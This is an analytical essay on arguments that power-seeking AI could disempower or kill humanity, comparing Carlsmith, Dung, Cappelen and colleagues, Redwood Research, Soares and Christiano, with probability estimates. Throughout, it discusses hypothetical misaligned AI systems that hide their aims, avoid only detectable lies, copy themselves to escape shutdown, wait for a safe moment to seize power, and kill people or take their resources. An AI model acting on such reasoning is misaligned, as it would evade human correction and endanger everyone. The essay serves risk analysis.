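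### From a trillion dollars of damage to lost control

Premise 4 sets its threshold in dollars, but premise 5 is about who has power, and a disaster can cause enormous financial damage without changing who has power. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion, yet the pandemic did not disempower humanity. He sees "a very big difference" between damage on this scale and the complete disempowerment of humanity, and puts the chance that the first would lead to the second at 40%.

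Most of the remaining 60% comes from what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it. This could be as easy as a laboratory shutting down an AI system it catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. A frightening enough failure might lead to bans that seem politically impossible now. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from other technologies. Accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and there are fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950.

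The systems trying to take power would also face a better-defended world than the one he was writing in. People would have other AI systems to help them detect and resist misbehaviour, and misaligned systems with different objectives might hinder one another. A system that is better than humans at some tasks might still need laboratories, factories or large amounts of computing power, which are hard to obtain and hide.

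But Carlsmith doesn't think people can rely on early failures, or "warning shots", to protect them. People may notice a fault without managing to fix it, and a system that developers punish for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, so warning shots could become rarer even if the underlying problem hasn't improved. Some developers might also continue despite knowing the danger. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. The greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

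If safer methods cost more or produce weaker systems, cautious developers will fall behind reckless ones. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment because an open bid for power is too risky, then make one when other systems have caused enough disorder to make it worthwhile.

An outcome between correction and defeat is also possible. People might be unable to remove a misaligned system, or unwilling to accept the damage, for instance if destroying all its copies required shutting down the internet. They might then compromise, keeping some power and leaving the rest to the system. Premise 5 would then be false, at least temporarily. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share.

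### Why the premise says "disempowering"

Carlsmith defends premise 5 at some length but does not explain why it refers to disempowering people rather than killing them. His reasons therefore have to be inferred, but several passages in his report support the same explanation.

Carlsmith's argument is about power from the beginning. An APS system understands what it could do with power over humans, premises 3 and 4 are about systems that seek power, and premise 5 is that some of these efforts will succeed completely. If premise 5 were about killing, Carlsmith would have to explain why systems that had already taken power would go on to kill everyone.

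"Disempowering" also fits a world with many AI systems. Carlsmith thinks the risk is broader than the scenario discussions often assume, in which one misaligned agent comes to dominate everything. Many systems might compete and cooperate in complicated ways, and he is concerned with whether "humans have been left out". He notes that no single person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees have no power in it. Chimpanzees also show that a species can be disempowered without going extinct.

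Carlsmith then lists eleven things that could affect whether an attempt to gain power succeeds, including secrecy, money, computing power, human labour, social influence and, last, destructive capacity. He calls widespread destruction, coercion "and even extinction" one salient route to disempowering humans, which makes extinction a means to the outcome in premise 5. A system might have reason to take this route if people were threatening its objectives or competing with it for resources. Apparently with Yudkowsky's line in mind, he adds that the system needn't hate humans or want their atoms.

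Training might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly but leave it willing to gain power in other ways. Such a system might sell useful services, accumulate money and influence, and end up beyond anyone's control. A premise about killing would not cover this kind of takeover.

Carlsmith comes closest to comparing possible wordings in a footnote about the vagueness of his premises. He says that two people who disagree about whether AI systems will be "much harder" to align may have different things in mind, but that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 "seems less ambiguous in meaning". It is also less ambiguous than "existential catastrophe", for which he invites readers to substitute their own definition. Premise 5 lets readers discuss how likely disempowerment is before they agree on how bad it would be. But extinction would be clearer still,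 so clarity alone can't explain the choice.

Another, simpler explanation may be that disempowerment includes the cases in which everyone dies, so a premise about it covers every takeover that worries Carlsmith. A premise about extinction would exclude some of them and lower his estimate. If Redwood Research is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, his 5.4% for disempowerment would become roughly 1.4% for extinction by the same route.

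Carlsmith's wider wording requires an extra premise. If premise 5 ended with everyone dead, most readers would accept with little argument that a catastrophe had occurred. Because it ends with people out of power but possibly alive, a reader can reasonably ask why that is so bad, and Carlsmith needs premise 6 to answer. He gives premise 6 a probability of 95%, while admitting that he hasn't thought about it very much.

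### The reviews

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review a draft of the report, including an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team. Carlsmith published their comments, some replies, and each reviewer's probabilities and main objections in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In October 2023 he added the results of a similar survey of 21 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

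The superforecasters also answered a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the suspicion that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. This suspicion also applies to the choice of outcome, because an argument that went on to extinction would need at least one more step. A low final number might then partly reflect people's reluctance to give any step a high probability. If the argument leaves that step out, the uncertainty remains, and the final number is no longer a probability of extinction.

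### Two later arguments

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) discuss an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made longer arguments for existential risk, including Carlsmith and the philosopher Leonard Dung.

Dung's argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and extinction is his example of what that could mean. It has five premises:

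1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds it, at least some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls a system capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, which has to establish that people could not stop the system. Carlsmith addresses much the same issue in his own fifth premise, under the heading of correction, and gives people better than even odds of stopping the system.

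Dung also uses chimpanzees to illustrate permanent disempowerment, since their lives depend on human plans they can't influence. He adds that AI systems disempower people only if they use their power over people's lives. A system that could overrule everyone but never did would not have disempowered anyone in his sense.

Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because AI systems could use the resources people need, killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference, and he can't see why systems that didn't need human labour would keep people alive. But his premises include neither this claim nor the reasons for it, so his conclusion would be unaffected if all three reasons were bad.

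Dung also has no equivalent of Carlsmith's catastrophe premise, and doesn't need one. Carlsmith sets out to show that an existential catastrophe might occur, so he has to argue that losing power would be one. Dung's conclusion covers what will happen to humanity but not how bad it is. He discusses that afterwards, pointing to the billions of people who would die or suffer serious harm and the future generations who would never exist or would live without power.

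Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy humanity" more loosely than the phrase suggests, for any of three possible outcomes over the next few thousand years. The first is extinction, and the second is near-extinction, a drastic fall in the human population that lasts for thousands of years. The third is a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

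The table compares this with permanent disempowerment as Carlsmith and Dung use the term.

| What happens | Permanent disempowerment? | Destruction, for Cappelen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over and everyone dies | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems rule for good, and people can make no meaningful choices | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems rule for good, but people run their own private lives | Yes | No |
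| An AI disaster leaves a tiny population for thousands of years, with no AI systems over it | No | Yes |

The third row makes the biggest difference. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future they call subjugation, in which AI systems seize the Earth and leave humans to flourish within limits, in something like a wildlife refuge. In happier versions, the systems take over world government but otherwise leave people alone. People might even come to worship them, and be no more miserable serving them than religious people are serving their gods today. Cappelen and colleagues count such futures among the ways humanity could survive, although they grant that the refuge wouldn't fully qualify on some definitions. Carlsmith and Dung would count the same futures as defeats for humanity.

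Anyone who argues that AI will destroy humanity in this sense has to show both that the systems will take control and that they will have a reason to kill people, drastically reduce their numbers or deprive them of meaningful choice. Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity would survive if the systems were merely indifferent to it, perhaps because they cared only about obscure mathematics or wanted to leave and explore space.

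They give several reasons to doubt that things will turn out so well. AI companies want to sell artificial workers, and a good worker promotes its employer's interests, which often conflict with other people's. Because of instrumental convergence, even an indifferent system has reasons to compete for resources and resist human control. And if indifferent systems did leave for space, the companies would try to build others that stayed and did useful work.

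These are good reasons to expect conflict, but the comparison with nation-states suggests that conflict needn't end in destruction. Rory Svarc raised this point against Cappelen and colleagues. They are sympathetic to it, but answer that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only between parties that can hurt each other, and that humans may be unable to deter machines vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that over thousands of years, even nation-states run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe.

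They also suggest that a desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to lead to disaster if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems, took the products of their work and frustrated most of their goals. This means estimating how badly people will treat the systems and how likely that treatment is to lead to catastrophe. An argument that stopped at disempowerment would need neither estimate if the systems could take control and leave people alone.

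Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, asks about a future in which people survive but have too few resources to live well. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition leaves this out, but they doubt it is very likely. They argue that if machines competed with people for resources and pushed them down to subsistence, the machines would presumably go on to push them below it. They assume that nothing would make the machines stop at subsistence.

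### What the probabilities measure

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by asking how humanity might escape it. They describe four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. The systems might become powerful but have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Or people might reliably detect and disable those that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the calculation again involves multiplying, with each probability conditional on the earlier failures. If each story had an even chance of coming true, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of destruction would be about 6%:

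0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) objects that there may be other ways to survive. For example, some powerful AI systems might be aligned and hold the misaligned ones in check. If this fifth story also had an even chance, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 3%. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on this probability. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that don't fit its premises. He recommends using the two methods together.

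Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but think their upper bound is fairly close to the truth. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels. Something else might keep your friend away, but it would be odd if the real reason weren't on your list.

The two bounds can enclose a single probability only if they apply to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5.4% is a lower bound on permanent disempowerment, which includes futures where AI systems govern and people live freely in private. Cappelen and colleagues count those futures as survival. Someone who thought this kind of takeover fairly likely, and every other kind very unlikely, could accept Carlsmith's 5.4% and still put the probability of destruction, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, well below that. Combining the two methods would first require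 deciding whether such futures count as survival.

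## What must be added to get from takeover to extinction

Carlsmith's fifth premise covers futures in which AI systems rule and people go on living. Anyone who expects extinction has to explain why those futures won't happen, and the explanation depends on when the killing happens. A system might kill people to take power, in which case killing has to work better than hiding, bargaining or making itself indispensable. Or it might take power by other means and kill people afterwards. By then people can't interfere, so the system would need some other reason to kill them.

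Redwood Research identifies three causes of death in a takeover. Each assumes something that the argument for power-seeking doesn't supply.

| Cause of death | What it assumes besides power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Killing large numbers of people helps the systems take power or keep it | People are still a threat, and killing them deals with the threat better than the alternatives would |
| Industrial expansion destroys the conditions for human life | The systems want to expand, and nothing gives them enough reason to keep people alive while they do it |
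| The systems want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them | The systems have a goal, or an offer from someone else, that specifically concerns people |

### Killing people to take power

The stronger an AI system is relative to humanity, the less reason it has to kill people to protect itself. A system only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole faces the risk that people will fight back, sabotage it or build a rival, and it might be safer if most of them were dead. A far stronger system could protect itself with a tiny share of its resources. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

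Redwood Research thinks that having many rogue systems in different situations makes it more likely that one of them would gain from mass deaths. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But a system might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer.

Human coups typically kill a small fraction of a country's population. An AI takeover might differ, because a general who seizes a country usually wants people to rule over, and an AI system might have no use for them. But plotters also avoid bloodshed because it provokes resistance and makes the result harder to predict, and an AI system that was already steadily gaining influence would have the same reason to avoid it.

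Killing many people is also much easier than killing everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described a study he led of how hard human extinction would be to bring about. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

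The team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through a pandemic or climate change, but they thought it would be immensely difficult to cause, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

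According to Vermeer, to cause human extinction an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support once society began to collapse. He accepts that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

These requirements are hard for a system to meet while it still faces human opposition. They are much easier to meet after a complete takeover, because the system already controls the infrastructure and no longer needs to deceive anyone. The RAND study is therefore evidence mainly against extinction as a way of taking power. It also examined familiar threats, and provides little evidence about how an economy run entirely by machines would affect the planet over decades.

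A system fighting for power would also have little reason to kill the last survivors of a catastrophe, who would probably live in small, isolated communities where they would be hard to reach and unable to do much harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction has to show that intervention, survival and adaptation all fail, across populations that live in very different circumstances. Evidence that the disaster would begin or spread doesn't show this.

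Setting aside takeovers in which industrial expansion causes extinction, Redwood Research guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, but would lead to extinction only about 5% of the time.

### Systems that want people dead

Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, so it gives no reason to expect AI systems to want people dead as an end in itself. A final goal that involved killing people would have to come from training, which Redwood Research considers unlikely but possible. Training data is full of people, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which Redwood Research counts as killing them. Some other party could also conceivably pay for harm to humans or use it as a threat.

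But a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time. Redwood Research estimates an 8% chance of many deaths from this cause and a 4% chance of extinction.

### The resource argument

Most arguments for extinction rely on a third cause, which is that people would die because the systems had other uses for what people need. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is the best-known version, though it makes the argument seem to be about human bodies. The greater danger is to the places where people live. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and industry on a large enough scale could remove any of these even if the systems were indifferent to people.

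Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy and matter.
2. The places where people live contain energy and matter.
3. After a takeover, people can't stop AI systems from using them.
4. The systems would gain more by using them than it would cost to extract them.
5. Nothing else gives the systems a strong enough reason to leave people what they need to live.

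Instrumental convergence provides the first step, and a takeover provides the third. The fourth is a claim about physics and economics. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the fifth, a claim about what the systems care about and whom they deal with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of the argument. Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which can be in various states. An agent takes actions in each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. Resources gained in one region can be spent in another, and this is the only way in which regions affect each other. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

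U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. If people live in such a region, it might seem that the agent would leave them alone, since nothing that happens there matters to it.

The model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the agent can do something in the people's region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because it takes energy but the panels eventually generate more than that. Let *u* be the most the agent could achieve elsewhere without resources from the people's region, and *b* what it could achieve elsewhere with them. If *b* is greater than *u*, every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region.

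Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend this to an agent that does care about the region. If Δ is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility, the agent will still take resources from it whenever

b − u > Δ

The agent takes a region's resources if they are worth more to it elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region. If the resources are worth 10 units elsewhere and the agent could lose at most 3 in the region, it takes them. If it could lose as much as 12, the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes them.

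By itself, this result shows only that the agent will do something in the people's region to gain resources, which could be as little as putting a single solar panel in a desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more drastic result from an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

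Suppose the people's region reads 1010, the agent is indifferent to it, and the only other region reads 0000. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own cells to change the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four cells in the people's region, it can change all four of its own and end up with four 1s. In general, the agent burns everything in a region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one cell, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to be worth changing.

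An agent that cares about the region may not help the people in it. If the agent also puts some weight on 1s in the people's region, it will burn the cells there or set them to 1, and leave at most one 0. People who liked the pattern 1010 lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent's concern protects people only if the agent cares about roughly the right things.

They use the model to answer the objection that the rest of the universe contains far more energy than the Earth. An agent that can mine the asteroids doesn't have to choose between them and the Earth, so it gains by taking the Earth's resources too if they are worth more than the resources it uses up in collecting them. They estimate that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about another 100 million joules. Anyone able to collect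 this energy would gain from it, though the energy in the living matter equals only about ten days of sunlight.

Other writers have suggested that AI systems would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. In the model, this depends on how much more powerful the system is. People can expect to trade with a system that isn't much more powerful than they are, but not necessarily with one that can rearrange their region as it likes.

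The model's agent knows everything relevant to its plans, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit no real system will. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, and the model handles rival agents only by assuming that the agent can predict them. Another assumption, that the agent values only the final state of the universe, matters a lot for extinction because it means the agent can't object to anything that happens along the way. The model can't represent someone who would refuse to kill a stranger for money even if the world would look the same in a million years.

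### The case that everyone dies

Soares, now president of MIRI, returned to the subject in a 2023 essay. He asked why an AI system that was truly indifferent to people would kill them, and gave several answers, any of which he thought would be enough. The first was energy, as in the model. The second was that a system could kill everyone without touching the Earth, by building collectors around the sun that captured its light and left the Earth to freeze.

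His third answer was that people could threaten the AI's safety. Having just built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a real competitor. Soares argued that getting rid of people would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to evade surveillance. But a system with vast resources might be able to assign several AI guards to every person and use only a negligible share of those resources.

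Soares answered the point that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that humans can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. He thought horses were a better guide to how AI would treat people. Their numbers fell steeply after the car was invented, and those that remain are mostly there because some people like them. By analogy, people would survive only if AI systems enjoyed having them around more than anything else the systems could make from the same matter.

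All of this depends on the systems being indifferent to people. When Christiano challenged him, Soares acknowledged that a complete argument also has to show that AI systems are unlikely to care about people at all. He thinks they are unlikely to because making a very capable system care even slightly about people, in a way that survives the system's own reflection, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

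Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state their conclusion, extinction, in the title of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. They argue that superintelligent systems would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, reports that on their account the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. The chess comparison supports the claim that people would lose control, but it doesn't show that they would then die, because a chess program gains nothing from its opponent after checkmate.

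The step from takeover to extinction again depends on how AI systems use resources. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people at all and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This argument, too, assumes that the systems have no concern for people.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* reaches a similar conclusion by considering plans. It argues that if we chose at random among all the plans that would achieve some technological feat far beyond human abilities, such as running a fast working copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. The danger would come from the plan itself, whatever kind of mind had produced it. This illustrates that success at a hard task doesn't guarantee safety. But counting plans has the same weakness as counting goals,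 since people who train AI systems don't choose either at random.

Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven. It says the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The risk also depends on a fourth question that the review does not list, which is whether AI systems that had overthrown humanity would then kill everyone.

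### What it would cost to spare people

The main reply to the resource argument is that, although an indifferent system would kill everyone, total indifference is unlikely. Redwood Research argues that keeping people alive would take so few resources that a very slight reason to do it could be enough.

Keeping people alive would mainly delay the system's expansion into space. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies are moving out of reach, and a system trying to acquire as much matter as possible loses some of it for every month it waits to set out. But it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then build them, move people in, and continue expanding. Redwood Research thinks this would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The system would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually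 use.

Keeping the Earth itself in good condition would take more of the system's resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers might take about a trillionth. A system with only slight concern for people might therefore destroy the oceans and forests and keep the human population indoors.

In the earlier inequality, *b* − *u* is tiny because the resources taken from people are worth very little to the agent compared with everything else it can have. The agent's concern for people, Δ, only has to exceed that difference. Redwood Research could agree with Benson-Tilsen and Soares on the theorem and still disagree with them about whether people would survive.

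Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people already spend far more than that on things most of them hardly care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought it plausible that AI systems, whose preferences would be messy like people's, would care at least this much about the civilisation that made them.

Redwood Research also considers trade as a reason for the systems to spare people, even if their own preferences give them none. If the systems might one day meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humans alive, they would have a reason to keep some. More speculatively, the systems might engage in "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do in return. Someone far away who cared about human survival could then influence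 the systems without contacting them. Both kinds of trade require powerful beings elsewhere who care about people, which Redwood Research finds very likely, and AI systems that take such deals seriously, which it says isn't obvious.

An AI system with some reason to spare people might still not do so, and Redwood Research gives three ways this could happen. The system might be so impatient that a month's delay would be a serious loss, though an impatient system would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. Several systems might be competing, so that any system that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to the others. Or a system might care slightly about people but never act on it, just as human organisations often neglect easy tasks unrelated to their main business.

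Christiano considered conflict between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Moving a few days faster would add almost nothing to the total resources available to the systems, but it could determine which system gets them. He considered complete indifference to people a less likely cause of extinction.

A slight reason to spare people would also do little to prevent the other two causes of death. If killing people made a takeover much more likely to succeed, a system would have to care about them a great deal to spare them and accept the lower odds.

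### Why a little concern might not be enough

A billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. A system that slightly preferred a world with people to the same world without them might much prefer an extra galaxy of whatever else it valued. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. On this view, a system gives a weak preference a small share of its resources only if it also values variety, or values each extra galaxy less than the last.

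An agent may have another kind of concern, which makes it willing to give up a small share of what it has, however rich it turns out to be. Most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they cared little about its inhabitants, and learning that the galaxy was unusually large wouldn't change their minds. Agents like this put some weight on the wishes of those who already exist. The model leaves them out because they care about more than how matter ends up arranged.

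Nobody knows whether trained AI systems will care about people. Language models often write as if they do, but Soares doesn't take this as much evidence, because a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring about anything. Even if a model did have some concern for people, he expects that a much more powerful system would satisfy that concern with something other than living people. A system that valued friendly conversation, for example, might prefer machines that were better at it. Redwood Research's opponents also object to reasoning from the fact that humans have some regard for other creatures, since humans are a single example and evolved under conditions that AI training doesn't reproduce.

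One reader replied to Redwood Research that a takeover would itself be evidence that training had failed badly, and that any concern for people left in the systems would likely be distorted. Developers would have to get a lot right to give a system a stable concern for people, and if they managed it, there would probably be no takeover. The reader puts the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Most of that comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences acquired in training.

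This argument is right that a takeover would be evidence against concern for people, but it may overstate the strength of that evidence. Many motives are too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough to prevent an extermination. People clear forests despite caring somewhat about the animals that live there, and then pay for nature reserves. A system could take over merely because it prefers its own plans to human control, but to let everyone die when keeping them alive would take a billionth of its resources, it would have to care almost nothing about them, or care in a way that living people don't satisfy. Extinction by this route therefore requires a more extreme failure of alignment than disempowerment does, unless competition or impatience makes keeping people alive a greater sacrifice.

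Some futures in which people "survive" would comfort almost no one. Soares has pointed out that a system might store scans of human brains in case aliens wanted to buy them, and that most people would consider the scanned humans dead. He also agrees with Redwood Research on the larger point that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future even if it kept some humans in something like a zoo.

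### Putting numbers on it

Redwood Research gives an 85% chance that AI systems which had taken over would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough. The chance that a slight reason exists and suffices is then:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 70%

It adjusts this upwards because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the systems would have a strong reason to keep people alive, and because some systems might not want to expand quickly. Its final estimate is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

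| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Taking and keeping power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| Systems that want people dead | 4% |

These figures add up to 24%, or about 22% if the causes are independent and can overlap. Redwood Research rounds the total to about 25%. Its estimate that about half of all people would die also adds up deaths from different causes. Industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people on average. Of that, 15 points come from extinction, about 7 from takeovers in which it kills a large share of the population, and about 7 from takeovers in which it kills a smaller share. Deaths in the struggle for power make up most of the rest.

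The result depends heavily on the 85%. If we replace it with the reader's 10–15% and keep the rest of the first calculation, the chance that a slight reason to spare people exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten. The 85% and the 10–15% are both guesses about the motives of systems that don't exist, so the gap between them reflects how much is known better than either figure does.

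Christiano published his own probabilities in 2023, partly because people kept confusing his estimate for takeover with his estimate for deaths. He gave a 22% chance that AI systems would take over, made up of 15% for systems built by humans and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems built by AI. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of those 20 points, 11 came from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

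Dividing Christiano's 11% by his 22% suggests that most people would die in about half of takeovers, which is close to Redwood Research's view. But the two figures cover different periods. Christiano counted only deaths within ten years, while some of the takeovers in his 22% might happen later, so the proportion he expects could be higher. The death of most people is also not the same as extinction, although Christiano used the word "extinction" loosely when he added up his figures.

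He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of powerful AI at 46%. This total included 22 points for takeover, whether or not anyone died, 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day and had about "0.5 significant figures".

### From Carlsmith's estimate to extinction

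As noted earlier, Redwood Research's estimate would turn Carlsmith's 5.4% for permanent disempowerment into about 1.4% for extinction. The remainder is disempowerment with survivors:

0.054 × 0.75 ≈ 4%

If extinction followed nine in ten takeovers, the same 5.4% would divide into about 4.9% for extinction and 0.5% for disempowerment with survivors. That would more than triple the chance of extinction without changing the overall chance of disempowerment.

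These products show only how much the extinction step can matter. They aren't anyone's forecast, because the two estimates concern different events. Carlsmith's estimate includes takeovers through honest trade, which Redwood Research leaves out and which might well be less deadly than a violent seizure. The dates also differ, because Carlsmith's 2070 deadline applies to the loss of power, while the 1.4% would include deaths up to 300 years after a takeover.

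## Whether surviving without power is a catastrophe

If Redwood Research's guess about the extinction step is right, people would survive roughly three quarters of AI takeovers. Carlsmith's catastrophe premise therefore has to hold for cases in which people permanently lose power but survive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the claim of permanent disempowerment from the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe.

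### Carlsmith's case for the premise

Carlsmith defends the premise only briefly. He justifies the 95% by saying that permanent and unintended disempowerment would very likely be catastrophic for the potential value of civilisation's future, which nearly restates the premise. The rest of his discussion answers one kind of optimism about AI systems and then narrows the claim. He admits to having thought little about this premise, so the 95% is probably best read as a considered impression.

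He limits the claim to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and he thinks sharing it with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right. But he wants people to choose that path "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why".

It isn't obvious why the way AI systems gain power should matter to the value of the future. Two worlds could end up with identical AI systems in charge, one because people tested the systems for decades and then handed over power, the other because the systems seized it. From then on, the two futures could be equally good. If an existential catastrophe is a drastic loss of future value, the seizure could make the second world catastrophic only by doing lasting harm.

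The restriction makes more sense as a point about evidence. People who choose their successors can examine them, wait, and reject them, but systems that seize power have escaped that scrutiny. By the time premise 6 applies, these systems have also helped cause over a trillion dollars of damage and defeated every attempt to correct them, which suggests they care little about what people want.

The 95% also covers takeovers in which everyone dies. If extinction always counts as a catastrophe, then:

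P(catastrophe, given disempowerment) = P(everyone dies) + P(people survive) × P(catastrophe, if people survive)

With Redwood Research's figure of one quarter for extinction, reaching 95% requires a probability of about 93% that survival without power would be catastrophic:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.95

Someone who expected extinction in nine takeovers out of ten could reach the same total while giving only even odds that survival would be catastrophic:

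0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95

An argument about disempowerment can leave out extinction, but the less likely extinction is, the stronger the case must be that surviving without power would be a catastrophe. If someone accepted the one-quarter chance that disempowerment leads to extinction, and gave even odds that it would be a catastrophe if humans survived, premise 6 would fall to about 63% and Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 3.4%.

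### Whether AI systems might build a good future

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty of states to regulate AI, treats control and alignment as separate questions. It includes a case in which people can no longer control a very powerful AI system, but the system still behaves in ways that improve human welfare. The case doesn't refute Carlsmith, because the system is aligned and his premise concerns misaligned ones.

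A more direct objection is that even misaligned systems might do a lot of good. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents come to want similar things because those things are right. Carlsmith grants that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom claims only that intelligence and goals can vary independently in principle, and they might still be closely linked in practice. But he doubts that rightness would link them. If programmers built an AI system to lose at chess and then made it more intelligent, he wouldn't expect it to realise that it should be trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". The example is persuasive for a system with one fixed goal, but less so for systems whose goals are a mix of things learned from people, because reflection might change those goals.

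Intelligent agents might also become cooperative because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but points out that intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities. Cooperation is also less beneficial when one side is much more powerful, so he thinks it would be unwise to rely on it after a takeover.

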